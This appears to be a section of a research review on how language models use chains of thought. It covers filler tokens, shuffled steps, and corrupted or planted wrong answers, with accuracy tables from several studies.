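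Filler can also sharply reduce accuracy. When the researchers ran Qwen3.5-397B on their own machines, it solved 90.6% of the multiplication problems with ten worked examples and no filler. Fibonacci numbers raised that slightly, to 92.1%. A list of animals or fruits lowered it to zero, because the model stopped giving short answers and produced very long outputs. The names contain no wrong arithmetic, but they seem to have switched the model into a different kind of response. This is a priming effect of a sort, though not the one a mismatched chain is supposed to measure.

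Filler can also change accuracy on multiple-choice tests. *Expanding Computation Spaces of LLMs at Inference Time* (2025) reports experiments on MMLU and the science test ARC with spaces, new lines, tabs, dots, dashes and padding tokens, which developers normally use to make inputs the same length. The best filler raised accuracy by up to 12.4 points. More than 64 padding tokens severely lowered accuracy in every model except Llama 3.1 8B, which did better than its baseline even with 256.

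A change near zero under random tokens may therefore be the net result of some help and some disruption. On the task of adding a number to one fact, DeepSeek V3 scored about 10 points lower with scrambled counting or alphabet sequences than with orderly ones. Tokens drawn at random from the whole vocabulary are probably at least as disruptive. Ballon and colleagues' random control shows that this kind of text adds almost nothing on their tests, but a row of dots of the same length, which would be easy to test, might have done better. The gain may still be small, since a graduate-level science question is much harder to answer without written reasoning than a short sum.

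Researchers have compared reading with writing for filler, but not for mismatched chains. Claude Opus 4.5 reached 80.7% on multiplication when the researchers supplied repetitions of the word "pause", and 82.0% when it wrote them itself. *Reading Between the Dots* reports a similar result for Kimi K2.5, whose accuracy on linked equations rose from 28.7% to 39.2% when it wrote 25 dots. The latter score covers only the 71% of attempts in which the model followed the instruction to write only filler. Whether a model reads or writes meaningless text seems to make little difference, but these results don't show whether the same is true of coherent reasoning about the wrong problem, which a model might believe, correct or abandon.

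### Meaningless tokens before the question

Both 2026 studies of filler found that it has to come after the question to help. For Claude Opus 4.5, "pause" tokens raised multiplication accuracy by 8.9 points when placed after the question, but by only 1.6 when placed before it. On arithmetic, they raised accuracy by 6.7 points when placed after the question and lowered it by 1.6 when placed before. This makes sense if the model uses the extra positions to work on the problem, because each token can draw only on earlier tokens.

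Shi, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Meaningless Tokens, Meaningful Gains*, nevertheless got better answers by inserting a row of slashes between the system prompt, which contains the general instructions, and the question. All six models they tested improved, by 0.3 to 2.6 points on 500 competition problems from MATH and by 0.2 to 5.2 points on AIME 2024. The effect depended heavily on where the slashes went, as the table shows for a model that solved 72.4% of the MATH problems without them.

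| Position of the slashes | Accuracy on MATH problems (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 72.4 |
| Before the system prompt | 69.6 |
| Between the system prompt and the question | 75.0 |
| At a random point in the input | 51.2 |
| After the question | 0.0 |

The model scored zero when the prompt ended with slashes because it kept writing slashes. In the studies that found a benefit from filler placed after the question, a cue such as "Answer:" followed the filler, and the worked examples usually showed the model what to do next.

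Most of these gains are small, and AIME has few problems, although averaging over five runs makes the results somewhat steadier. The effect also depends on the token. Shi and colleagues compared slashes with question marks and kept the best-performing length of each, which favours the filler. Even so, question marks lowered accuracy on the MATH problems for three of the six models. Long rows of filler sharply reduced performance.

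Their explanation concerns the model's first layer and has three steps:

1. A model combines information from earlier tokens using attention weights that add up to one. The slashes take a share of this total, which leaves less for the original tokens.
2. Repeated slashes have almost identical internal representations, so together they push the result in nearly the same direction. The new attention output is roughly λ × the old output + a small shift, where λ is less than one.
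3. This change spreads out the values, called activations, in the next part of the layer. Fewer of them are close to zero and more are large.

Shi and colleagues suggest that this helps with mathematics because digits, operators and conjunctions have more activations near zero than other words do, so the model may represent them too weakly. Repeating the word "he" 55 times also improved accuracy, which fits this explanation because a repeated word is as uniform as a repeated slash. A random sentence did not help. Its words have different representations, which push the result in different directions and add meaning unrelated to the question. The same reasoning would apply to random tokens and mismatched chains, although Shi and colleagues did not test either.

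They tested the mechanism by removing the slashes and moving near-zero activations outwards directly. On the MATH problems, this raised Llama 3.1 8B from 43.0% to 45.8%, compared with 44.9% for the slashes. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, it added only 1.0 point, compared with 2.6 for the slashes. These results make the explanation plausible, but two interventions can produce similar scores in different ways.

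These models also wrote out their solutions after reading the slashes, whereas the models in the 2026 filler studies had to answer immediately. Any benefit from the slashes could therefore have come from improvements in the written reasoning. Requiring the models to answer right after the slashes would show whether the slashes help without written reasoning.

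## How much of the gain survives when steps, words or tokens are shuffled?

Shuffling a chain's tokens removes most of its benefit, as Ballon and colleagues found when they forced models to answer multiple-choice questions. Shuffling larger pieces usually does much less damage. Chen and colleagues tested pieces of several sizes on the Allen Institute for AI's OLMo-3.1-32B, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B and DeepSeek-V3.1-671B. Each model wrote chains for AIME 2025, GPQA Diamond and CodeElo, a set of programming-contest problems, then read altered versions of its own chains and had to answer immediately. For CodeElo, the answer was a C++ program, counted as correct if it passed a fixed set of tests.

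The table shows accuracy in percent.

| Test and model | Original | Lines shuffled | Words shuffled | Tokens shuffled | Random tokens | No chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **AIME 2025** | | | | | | |
| OLMo | 78.0 | 78.0 | 77.7 | 1.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| GPT-OSS | 91.3 | 90.9 | 62.2 | 3.3 | 12.5 | 4.0 |
| DeepSeek | 88.7 | 89.7 | 89.7 | 16.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| **GPQA Diamond** | | | | | | |
| OLMo | 58.1 | 55.6 | 48.0 | 26.8 | 28.3 | 35.9 |
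| GPT-OSS | 71.2 | 71.2 | 55.6 | 44.4 | 36.9 | 44.4 |
| DeepSeek | 78.8 | 78.8 | 69.7 | 56.1 | 49.5 | 47.0 |
| **CodeElo** | | | | | | |
| OLMo | 55.9 | 46.3 | 0.25 | 12.8 | 10.8 | 7.6 |
| GPT-OSS | 50.2 | 43.4 | 31.1 | 27.5 | 13.7 | 21.8 |
| DeepSeek | 63.5 | 61.0 | 27.2 | 20.8 | 17.9 | 0.0 |

Shuffling the lines had little effect on AIME and GPQA Diamond. It changed AIME accuracy by at most one point. On GPQA Diamond, it lowered OLMo's accuracy by 2.5 points and did not lower that of the other two models.

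One of the AIME chains shows how this is possible. The problem is to find the sum of all number bases above 9 in which the numeral 17 divides the numeral 97. In base b, the chain's first steps write these numerals as b + 7 and 9b + 7, then show that b + 7 must divide 56, which gives the bases 21 and 49. The later line "Thus the required sum is 21+49 = 70." contains two intermediate results, the last calculation and the answer, so it is just as informative at the top of the chain as at the bottom.

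Shuffling all the words breaks up that line, but OLMo and DeepSeek kept nearly all of the gain on AIME, and GPT-OSS kept 67%. This is probably partly because a long chain repeats its answer, so a model can find it among the shuffled words. GPT-OSS lost accuracy when Chen and colleagues masked the answer throughout the chain. On GPQA Diamond, where the answer is a letter, OLMo kept 55% of the gain with shuffled words, GPT-OSS kept 42% and DeepSeek kept 71%.

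Shuffled tokens gave almost no gain on AIME, except with DeepSeek. On GPQA Diamond, GPT-OSS scored exactly the same with shuffled tokens as with no chain of thought. This is close to the 0.3-point gain that Ballon and colleagues found for the same model and test.

Shuffling lowers accuracy more on code. Shuffling the lines lowered accuracy on CodeElo by 9.6 points for OLMo, 6.9 for GPT-OSS and 2.5 for DeepSeek. These drops, and OLMo's result on GPQA Diamond, contradict Chen and colleagues' statement that line shuffling lowers accuracy by less than half a point across all models and domains. Shuffling the words lowered OLMo's CodeElo accuracy from 55.9% to 0.25%, well below its score with no chain of thought.

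DeepSeek could still write working programs when the words of the chain were shuffled within each line and the lines were left in place. It scored 65.7%, slightly more than with the intact chain, while OLMo scored 3.9% under the same shuffling. OLMo may have continued in the scrambled style of the preceding text, which would do little harm to an answer such as 70 but would stop a program from running. This is a guess, because Chen and colleagues report no analysis of the failed programs.

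### What the random baselines add

Random tokens are a useful second baseline because a model may behave oddly when its reasoning section is empty. DeepSeek solved none of the CodeElo problems with an empty chain but 17.9% with a chain of random tokens, which contained no information about the problems. Its word-shuffled chains kept 43% of the gain measured from the empty chain, but 20% measured from random tokens. On AIME, DeepSeek scored zero under both baselines, so the share kept is the same with either one.

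With random tokens, GPT-OSS gained 8.5 points on AIME and lost about 8 on each of the other two tests. The effect of random tokens can therefore vary by test, even within a single model.

In the random-word control, which draws words according to their frequency in a chain, accuracy on AIME was between 0% and 3.3%. The same models scored 62% to 90% when the words were only shuffled. Chen and colleagues conclude that the useful information lies in which words appear rather than in their order. But the low accuracy is strange, because drawing words by frequency should preserve most of the words that matter. An answer that occurs seven times in a long chain has only about a 1 in 1,100 chance of being left out, so a model that could find it in the shuffled version should usually find it here too.

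OLMo's code results are odd in the other direction, with 14.8% for random words and 0.25% for shuffled ones. Both discrepancies would make sense if the word frequencies came from many chains. The random words would then rarely include the numbers from a given problem, and would be closer to general mathematical vocabulary than to the chain's own words. Without knowing which procedure produced the scores, we can't conclude much from the difference between random and shuffled words.

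### Why the answer has to be forced

Chen and colleagues tested the intact and empty chains with a forced answer and with free continuation. Forcing the answer changed accuracy by about one percentage point at most when the chain was intact, but with an empty chain it lowered AIME accuracy from 46.3% to zero for DeepSeek and from 28.3% to zero for OLMo.

Allowing free continuation instead of forcing an answer changes the total gain most for OLMo on CodeElo. With free continuation, OLMo solved 49.0% of the problems with an empty chain and 55.2% with its full chain. The chain therefore appears to add 6 points with free continuation, compared with 48 points under a forced answer. A shuffled chain tested with free continuation could score about 50% even if its contents had no effect on OLMo's answers.

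GPT-OSS, by contrast, gained no more than about 4 points on any of the three tests when it was allowed to continue. A researcher who had tested only that model might have concluded that forcing the answer was unnecessary.

### Is the tolerance learned in fine-tuning?

Models trained to reason at length might have learned to cope with messy chains. To test this, Chen and colleagues compared OLMo with its base model, which was trained to predict text but had no later training in reasoning and following instructions. The table gives forced-answer accuracy in percent.

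| Chain | AIME, base | AIME, tuned | GPQA, base | GPQA, tuned | CodeElo, base | CodeElo, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 78.3 | 78.0 | 59.6 | 58.1 | 53.2 | 55.9 |
| Lines shuffled | 78.7 | 78.0 | 57.1 | 55.6 | 37.9 | 46.3 |
| Words shuffled | 78.3 | 77.7 | 50.5 | 48.0 | 9.9 | 0.25 |
| Words shuffled within lines | 78.3 | 72.0 | 59.6 | 54.6 | 35.0 | 3.9 |
| No chain | 0.0 | 0.0 | 36.4 | 35.9 | 7.6 | 7.6 |

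On AIME and GPQA Diamond, the base model tolerated shuffling at least as well as the tuned one, so the tolerance can't have come from the later training. The original training text may have included many worked solutions, though, and the base model could have learned the tolerance from those.

The two versions differ much more on code. The tuned model did 8 points better with shuffled lines but 31 points worse with words shuffled inside the lines. If OLMo does copy the scrambled style into its programs, the later training seems to have strengthened that tendency.

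Chen and colleagues conjecture that models tolerate shuffling because of their architecture. Attention lets a model draw directly on any earlier token, and information about position enters separately. A model could then treat a chain as a loose set of constraints. They did not look inside the models to test this conjecture.

### How much local order is enough?

Chen and colleagues shuffled the lines of a chain and also the words within each line, an intermediate case between shuffling only the lines and shuffling all the words. This breaks up every phrase but keeps words from the same line near each other. On GPQA Diamond, it scored 7 to 9 points higher than shuffling words across the whole chain. On AIME, GPT-OSS scored 82.1% with the within-line shuffle and 62.2% with the full shuffle, although OLMo scored 5 points lower with the within-line shuffle. Keeping related words together often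 helps, even when they are out of order.

Wang and Wei studied this middle range in more detail, using eight pairings of a model that wrote the chains with a model that read them. In some pairings, the same model wrote and read the chains. In the main one, Qwen3.5-35B wrote them and Qwen2.5-14B, an older, smaller model, read them. The reader received the chain as if it were its own earlier reply, followed by a request for only the letter of the answer. Wang and Wei then compared the probabilities it assigned to the letters.

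The table shows the main pairing's accuracy on 1,500 MMLU-Pro questions, pooled from three samples of 500, and on MATH-Hard, a set of difficult competition problems with open-ended answers.

| Chain supplied | MMLU-Pro (%) | Share of gain | MATH-Hard (%) | Share of gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.9 | 0% | 11.8 | 0% |
| Words shuffled | 69.6 | 57% | 36.8 | 41% |
| Two-word blocks shuffled | 75.9 | 76% | 49.5 | 62% |
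| Three-word blocks shuffled | 78.3 | 83% | 57.3 | 75% |
| Five-word blocks shuffled | 81.3 | 92% | 65.7 | 89% |
| Sentences shuffled | 83.5 | 98% | 70.8 | 98% |
| Original | 84.2 | 100% | 72.3 | 100% |

Sentence order again made almost no difference. None of the eight pairings lost more than 2.7 points on MMLU-Pro when the sentences were shuffled. More than half of the gain there survived even when all the words were in random order. Such a chain no longer looks like careful reasoning, so format priming probably doesn't explain that part of the gain.

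The share of the gain that survived a word shuffle varied between pairings and tended to be larger for readers that scored higher without a chain. On MMLU-Pro, two readers that scored about 28% without a chain kept 41% and 48% of the gain. Readers that scored about 50% kept 55% and 57%, and those that scored between 57% and 63% kept 71% to 78%. This is probably because a stronger reader can rebuild more of the argument from the shuffled words, or needs only a reminder of the relevant facts.

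To measure how quickly accuracy returns as the blocks get longer, Wang and Wei defined a gap-recovery statistic. Let A(words) be accuracy with all the words shuffled, A(sentences) accuracy with whole sentences shuffled, and A(*n*) accuracy with blocks of *n* words shuffled. Then

gap recovery = (A(*n*) − A(words)) ÷ (A(sentences) − A(words))

For three-word blocks on MMLU-Pro, the share of the gap recovered is (78.3 − 69.6) ÷ (83.5 − 69.6) = 8.7 ÷ 13.9, or about 0.63. For two-word blocks it is 0.45. Wang and Wei compare tasks by the shortest block length that recovers at least half of the gap, which here is three words. Across all pairings, this length was two or three words on MMLU-Pro and three or five on MATH-Hard. Open-ended calculations may need longer intact blocks because Wang and Wei count an equation such as 24 − 9 = 15 as five words.

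Gap recovery leaves out the 57% of the gain that the words provide in any order. Like the residual share, it is unstable when its denominator is small. On MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, one pairing scored 92.4% with words shuffled and 93.0% with sentences shuffled. Shuffling two-word blocks gave 92.9% and three-word blocks 92.7%. That difference of about three questions in 1,500 lowered gap recovery from 0.83 to 0.50.

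### Topic, tolerance and local phrases

A shuffled chain might help only because its words are on the right topic. To test this, Wang and Wei replaced each chain with a Wikipedia passage on the same topic, cut to the same length. They chose the passage for each question by searching 12,015 paragraphs with BM25, a standard method that ranks texts by the words they share with a query. The passages had relevant vocabulary in normal word order but no reasoning about the question. Wang and Wei concluded that general topical context is not the main source of the gain.

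Comparing a chain with the best-matching encyclopedia paragraph on the same subject is a demanding test in one way, because the paragraph may contain the fact the question asks for. It is lenient in another way, because a model chose the chain's words while trying to solve the problem, and they include the names and numbers that turned out to matter. The encyclopedia paragraph won't match that selection. The control therefore separates the effect of the topic from the effect of the chain's words, but it doesn't separate the effect of those words from the effect of the conclusions they reveal.

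Wang and Wei concluded that language models' general ability to read scrambled text was not the main explanation for their results either. They tested this by supplying no chain and shuffling the question itself in blocks of different lengths, leaving the answer options intact. If general tolerance explained the results, shuffling the question should have produced the same pattern of recovery as shuffling the chain.

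They also looked for the layers where short phrases start to matter by copying hidden states from one run of the model into another, a method called patching. One run used the chain with all its words shuffled, and the other used the chain in three-word blocks. The early and middle layers already contained most of the difference between the two runs.

That timing is consistent with the model combining neighbouring words early and using the result later, but it doesn't show what the model computes from those words. A block such as "less than water" might trigger an association learned in training, or the model might read it as a fragment of a claim and complete the argument itself.

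Analyses of the chains' text also suggest that short phrases matter. Wang and Wei marked the words most relevant to the answer and found that 64% to 70% of the relevant material on MMLU-Pro and MedQA lay in runs of three words or fewer. On LogiQA, a test of logical reasoning, the relevant material was spread over longer stretches. They also measured how strongly each token in the MMLU-Pro chains affected the probability of the right answer, and found that the most influential stretches averaged 2.2 tokens.

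Wang and Wei call their explanation local co-occurrence activation, meaning that the words of a finished chain and their close neighbours trigger the right answer without the reader having to follow the argument from start to finish. These words and phrases are still largely specific to the problem, since a chain about another question would supply different ones.

### When does the order of steps matter to a reader?

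Small models lose more from shuffled steps than large ones do, and in arithmetic most of the loss comes from moving the step that contains the answer away from the end. In *The Readout Shortcut*, Liu (2026) gave models with one to three billion parameters chains of thought for GSM8K problems. With the steps shuffled, Qwen2.5-1.5B kept 68% of the gain and Llama-3.2-1B kept 83%. Liu then shuffled all the steps except the one containing the answer, which stayed at the end. This restored 99% of the lost accuracy for Qwen and 93% for Llama.

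Liu also moved the answer step through the chain. Accuracy rose by 7 to 10 points as the step moved from the start to three quarters of the way through, then by 31 points for Qwen and 20 for Llama when it reached the end. These models rely on the last position for the answer, and a shuffle usually puts something else there, so their loss of accuracy under shuffling is weak evidence of whether they follow the steps in order.

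Shuffling did much more damage on two tasks without numerical answers. In one, the model must work out the order of several objects from clues, and in the other, it must track who holds which object after a series of swaps. Qwen kept 44% of its above-chance accuracy on the first task and 46% on the second, while Llama kept 21% and 7%.

The swapping task shows why the order of steps can carry information. A typical chain records who holds what after every swap, and only the last record is still correct at the end. Each line was true at some moment, but once the lines are shuffled there may be no way to tell which is the latest. An equation such as "21+49 = 70" is true wherever it appears. We should therefore not expect the tolerance to shuffling found on AIME in tasks where later steps replace earlier ones.

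Researchers have started to use a line shuffle to train models as well as to test them. Yu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *CRoS*, score a chain by how much shuffling its lines lowers the probability of the model's answer:

score = ℓ(original chain) − average ℓ(shuffled chains)

Here ℓ is the average log-probability of the answer's tokens, computed with a copy of the model from before the training. The score uses only shuffles that differ enough from the original order. During reinforcement learning, a correct answer earns a bonus if its chain ranks high on this score among the correct attempts at the same problem. A model can therefore raise its reward by writing chains that make the answer more likely in their original order than when shuffled.

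Gemma-3-4B trained with the new reward solved 46.8% of 500 problems from five kinds of logic puzzle and game it was not trained on. It solved 41.8% when the reward depended only on the answer and format, and 43.8% when the reward used the best of four other measures of a chain's influence. On the two kinds it was trained on, it solved 34.5% at the default difficulty with either the new reward or the answer-and-format reward.

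The improvement is encouraging, but Liu's results suggest caution in interpreting the score. Shuffling lines can make an answer less likely just by moving the line that states it away from the end. A chain could therefore score highly because its conclusion comes last, even if the reader doesn't need the other steps in order.

### Reading out of order and writing out of order

A finished chain can be read as a collection of findings. Chen and colleagues suggest that models might therefore generate their reasoning steps in parallel and omit much of the prose, though they acknowledge that they tested only answer extraction. The shuffling results don't show that a model could have written the steps in a random order.

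In the bakery example, the reader can use "24 − 9 = 15" wherever it appears, because the writer has already worked out the 24. A writer who started with that line would have to calculate 4 × 6 without writing it down. Every shuffled chain in these experiments was first written in the ordinary order, so its writer could see the earlier results at each step. Training on disordered text is a different test. In *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, small models did worse on longer problems as more of the sentences in their training traces were scrambled.

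More direct evidence comes from changing the order in which a model writes. In *Thinking Out of Order*, Yu, Fu and colleagues (2026) told models to state the answer before the reasoning. Qwen2.5-7B writes from left to right, like most language models, so its reasoning came too late to affect the answer. It solved only about 23% of GSM8K problems, far fewer than in the usual order.

LLaDA, a diffusion language model, starts with a row of blanks, predicts all of them at once, and fills in the tokens it is most confident about before returning to the rest. It solved about 55% of the problems whether the reasoning or the answer came first on the page. It still relied on the reasoning when the answer came first, because the answer's position in the text doesn't determine when the model generates it.

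On a set of problems with formulas of graded difficulty, LLaDA tended to fix harder answers later when it could fill in tokens in any order. It fixed the answer to a simple sum after about 10 of 256 steps, and the answer to a nested formula after about 203. When the researchers made it fill in tokens strictly from left to right, it fixed both answers within the first 14 steps. It got almost none of the nested formulas right, even when it fixed their answers late.

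In *The Flexibility Trap*, Ni, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared free and left-to-right writing order in the same diffusion models. With one attempt per problem, the models often did as well or better in free order, but with many attempts, they solved more problems in left-to-right order. With 1,024 attempts at each HumanEval programming problem, LLaDA solved 21.3% of the problems only in left-to-right order and 0.6% only in free order.

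Ni and colleagues trace this to words such as "Therefore" and "Since", which the models tended to skip and fill in later. When a model writes from left to right, its choice of such a word can change the direction of the solution. When the model can write in any order, it has often already written the text on both sides before it fills the gap, so the word only has to connect them.

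## What happens when the numbers or the stated answer are corrupted?

Corrupting the numbers in a chain is meant to test how far a model relies on the calculations. Most chains end by stating their answer, though, so corrupting the end usually changes that answer too. If a model then answers 16 to the bakery problem instead of 15, it may have followed a faulty subtraction or copied the last number it read, and accuracy falls equally in both cases.

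Garcia tested whether the model was copying the stated answer. The GSM8K chains ended with a sentence such as "The answer is 24". Garcia corrupted the first, middle or last third of the steps, then did the same to chains with that sentence removed. The table shows accuracy in percent, along with results for MATH competition problems and a synthetic set.

| Model and chains | Intact | First third corrupted | Middle third corrupted | Last third corrupted |
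|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, answer line kept | 97.0 | 98.0 | 97.0 | 21.0 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, answer line removed | 96.0 | 94.3 | 89.7 | 92.0 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, answer line kept | 93.0 | 93.0 | 93.0 | 76.0 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, answer line removed | 90.0 | 90.0 | 87.0 | 88.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-7B on MATH, answer kept | 69.0 | 72.0 | 66.0 | 6.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-7B on MATH, answer removed | 54.0 | 56.0 | 39.0 | 51.0 |
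| Phi-3-mini, synthetic chains with no answer line | 80.0 | 3.3 | 71.7 | 70.0 |

Corrupting the last third of the chain lowered Qwen2.5-3B's accuracy by 76 points when the answer line was present and by 4 points when it was absent, a 19-fold difference. The model solved 6% of the problems without a chain, so the corrupted chains kept 16% of the gain from having a chain when the answer line was present and 96% when it was absent. The ratio is uncertain and could easily be 11 or 90. The 76-point drop comes from 100 problems and the 4-point drop from 300, and the 95% confidence interval for the smaller drop runs from 0.8 to 7.2 points.

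Tests on the original chains alone suggest that the last steps matter most and the middle ones not at all. But with the answer line removed, corrupting the middle third did the most damage. In the synthetic chains, where the early steps define the quantities and the late steps don't restate the answer, corrupting the first third ruined accuracy. When Garcia added a correct answer line to such chains, a small model's accuracy rose from 17% to 57%. With a wrong answer line, accuracy fell to zero, and the model repeated the wrong answer 62% of the time.

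The steps still help a model reach an answer. Garcia gave a model correct GSM8K chains one step at a time and asked for the answer after each. Accuracy was 2% with only the question, 5% after one step, 27% after two, 53% after three, 77% after four and 99% with the whole chain. Qwen2.5-3B also needed the steps it wrote itself. When stopped after the first, it could answer fewer than 4% of the problems it went on to solve. A model may therefore need the steps to work out an answer, yet ignore them when it reads a finished chain that states one.

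### Correct steps followed by a wrong answer

Garcia tested copying more directly by leaving all the steps correct and changing only the final answer, usually to a number close to the right one. The table shows the results in percent.

| Model | Accuracy, right answer line | Accuracy, wrong answer line | Repeated the wrong answer | Accuracy, no chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 97 | 28 | 63 | 6 |
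| Phi-3-mini (3.8B) | 33 | 0 | 47 | 8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 99 | 0 | 100 | 5 |
| Mistral-7B | 100 | 2 | 98 | 5 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-7B | 99 | 2 | 98 | 1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 100 | 27 | 73 | 0 |
| Qwen3-14B | 100 | 52 | 48 | 8 |
| Phi-4 (14B) | 85 | 39 | 30 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 96 | 94 | 1 | 30 |

Qwen2.5-7B could have got the right answer from the steps. With no answer line at all, it solved 99% of the problems, but with a wrong one it solved none. (These figures ignore stray minus signs, which this model often added. If a wrong sign counts as an error, it repeated the wrong answer on only 30% of problems, but it still never gave the right one.)

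The largest model repeated the wrong answer much less often, though part of the apparent decline comes from wording, because Garcia used a stronger version of the wrong statement for some models, including Qwen2.5-7B. With the plainer version, Qwen2.5-7B repeated the wrong answer on 59% of problems, Qwen2.5-14B on 6% and Qwen2.5-32B on 1%. With the stronger version, Qwen3-14B repeated it on 48%, so size alone doesn't prevent the effect. Garcia did not test the stronger version on the 32B model.

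Qwen2.5-32B could also solve 30% of the problems without a chain, which might have helped it avoid repeating the wrong answer. But on the 70 problems it could not solve that way, it repeated the wrong answer only once.

The models tested repeated a wrong answer much more often when it came at the end of the chain. Qwen2.5-7B repeated it on 59% of problems when it was in the last step, but on only 2% when Garcia moved it to a header before the question. In a larger test, models repeated a wrong answer 5% of the time when it came at the start of the chain, 1% in the middle and 39% at the end. This agrees with Liu's finding that small models read a correct answer best from the last position.

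Three further tests rule out simpler explanations:

- **Unfamiliar text.** Qwen2.5-3B repeated the wrong answer on 69% of problems when the steps were its own, compared with 63% for supplied steps.
- **Training to follow instructions.** The base version of Qwen2.5-7B, which had no such training, repeated the wrong answer on 90% of problems, more than the tuned version's 59%.
- **A habit of copying digits.** On 150 commonsense questions with answers in words, such as "grateful", Qwen2.5-3B repeated the wrong answer 76% of the time.

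### What to check before corrupting a chain

Garcia recommends three checks:

1. Ask the same questions without a chain, and go on only if the full chain gives clearly higher accuracy in a paired test.
2. Find out where the chains state their answer, and report it.
3. Corrupt the beginning, middle and end separately, and report all three results.

If the chains share an answer line, Garcia also advises repeating the whole test without it.

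The first check is meant to rule out question solvability, where the model can answer without the chain. One of Garcia's results fails this check. On the synthetic problems, Qwen2.5-3B scored 18.3% with a chain and 8.3% without one, but with 60 problems that difference could be due to chance. Its further drop to 1.7% when the first third of the chain was corrupt is therefore weak evidence about the chain.

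How well a model can answer without a chain of thought varies widely between tasks. In a 2023 study, Lanham and colleagues put a mistake into one sentence of a model's chain and measured how often its answer changed. On ARC Easy, a set of school science questions, the model scored 96% with or without a chain, and a mistake changed roughly 7% of its answers. On AQuA, a set of algebra problems, the chain raised accuracy from 28% to 43%, and a mistake changed about half of the answers.

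Their results also show that a test that looks only at accuracy can miss how strongly the chain influences the model's choice of answer. On LogiQA, the chain raised accuracy by only one point, from 42% to 43%, but inserting a mistake in the chain changed roughly 30% of the answers.

Garcia presents the GSM8K experiment as a repeat of Lanham and colleagues' method, but Garcia edited some steps and left the others as they were. Lanham and colleagues inserted a mistake and then had the model write the rest of the chain again, including the answer. The model could correct the mistake or carry it forward, and no answer line survived from the original chain. A surviving answer line is therefore a problem mainly for tests like Garcia's.

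The correct answer can also appear early in a chain. *Answer-Conditioned Chains of Thought Degrade Verifiable-Reasoning Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that about 36% of ordinary chains mention it within the first fifth of the reasoning. Some mentions may be coincidences, since a small number can turn up for other reasons, but a model that guesses early and then checks its guess would produce the same pattern.

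### Masking the numbers and removing the answer

Chen and colleagues masked or deleted parts of GPT-OSS-120B's chains of thought for AIME 2025 problems, then forced the model to answer. With no chain of thought, it solved 4.0% of the problems.

| Change to the chain | Accuracy (%) | Share of gain |
|---|---|---|
| None | 91.3 | 100% |
| Letters masked | 96.0 | 105% |
| Letters deleted | 90.0 | 98% |
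| Correct answer masked everywhere | 73.3 | 79% |
| Letters and correct answer masked | 68.1 | 73% |
| Letters and correct answer deleted | 58.7 | 63% |
| All digits masked | 0.0 | −5% |

Comparing masked letters with masked digits is unfair because every AIME answer is a whole number, so masking the digits also erases the answer wherever it appears. The score of zero could mean that the model needs the intermediate calculations, or only that it had no answer left to copy.

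Masking only the answer helps to decide between these explanations. Accuracy fell by 18 points, so copying probably accounts for some of the gain. But the model still solved 73.3% of the problems, so the other numbers were enough for most of them. Chen and colleagues did not try masking every number except the answer, which would show how much the answer helps on its own.

*Reasoning that Travels*, by Cheng and colleagues, at first seems to show something different. They gave small models increasingly long portions of a stronger model's chain, in steps of one tenth, and forced an answer at each step. On AIME, in cases where the stronger model was right and the small model became right at some point, 94.5% of the first correct answers came only once the chain had stated the answer. Few of these small models could answer correctly before that, while GPT-OSS-120B usually could when the answer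 was masked.

The experimental designs explain much of this. A masked chain still contains the last calculation and any checks that follow it, whereas a chain cut off before the answer usually lacks both. The answer and the calculation that produces it also tend to appear in the same tenth of the chain, so a small model that does the final calculation itself would look the same as one that copies the result.

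On MMLU-Pro, 64.4% of the first correct answers came before the chain had stated the answer. The partial reasoning didn't necessarily help, because the small models could already answer some of these questions without a chain. On ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles whose answers have many parts, 40.1% of the first correct answers came before the chain had stated the complete answer, but by then it had already given 82.8% of the parts on average.

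Wang and Wei likewise found little dependence on a stated answer in multiple-choice tests. They deleted every sentence that announced an answer, which removed 3% to 11% of the words. Accuracy did not change detectably on MMLU-Pro or MedQA, and it fell by about half a point on LogiQA. They also cut progressively more from the end of the chains, and accuracy declined almost in a straight line. If the model had depended on a conclusion at the end, accuracy should have dropped sharply as soon as that conclusion was cut.

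A chain of thought can still reveal the answer without stating it, for instance by rejecting all the other options. But deleting the words that a chain shared with the correct option lowered accuracy only slightly, so the model wasn't relying only on those words either.

### Why do false answers win in some tests and lose in others?

Chen and colleagues also inserted the sentence "Thus answer: 123." into GPT-OSS-120B's AIME chains, up to three times as often as the correct answer appeared. The table gives accuracy in percent.

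| Chain | No false answers | As many as correct ones | Twice as many | Three times as many |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 91.3 | 91.6 | 91.6 | 91.3 |
| Letters deleted | 90.0 | 90.7 | 90.7 | 90.0 |
| Lines shuffled | 90.9 | 90.0 | 87.3 | 86.3 |
| Letters deleted, lines shuffled | 83.3 | 83.3 | 83.3 | 83.3 |
| Words shuffled | 62.2 | 61.5 | 64.2 | 64.9 |
| Letters deleted, words shuffled | 37.3 | 35.3 | 27.0 | 30.3 |

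Chen and colleagues report in one place that false answers left accuracy unchanged at 91.3%, and in another at 83.3%. Both figures are correct, the first for the original chain and the second for a chain with its letters removed and its lines shuffled. Their broader conclusion that false answers have no effect is too strong, because false answers lowered accuracy by 4.6 points when only the lines were shuffled and by 7 points when the letters were removed and the words shuffled.

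Chen and colleagues' chains contained the correct answer throughout, so a model that copies could still copy the right number. Their result may therefore be compatible with Garcia's, although it looks like the opposite. Their experiment is good evidence that GPT-OSS-120B doesn't just pick the answer it sees most often, but much weaker evidence about what the model would do if the only stated answer were wrong.

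The false answers also differed in plausibility. Chen and colleagues used 123 for every problem, and usually nothing in the chain leads to that number. Garcia's wrong answers were close to the right ones and appeared where the conclusion belongs. The answer's position may also explain the small loss with shuffled lines, because shuffling can leave "Thus answer: 123." at the end of the chain.

Model size probably contributes too. GPT-OSS-120B is almost four times as large as the biggest model in Garcia's tests, which was already hard to mislead. The type of question may also matter. Models rarely followed the wrong options that Wang and Wei planted, but those chains contained a whole argument about several options rather than a sum with a single result.

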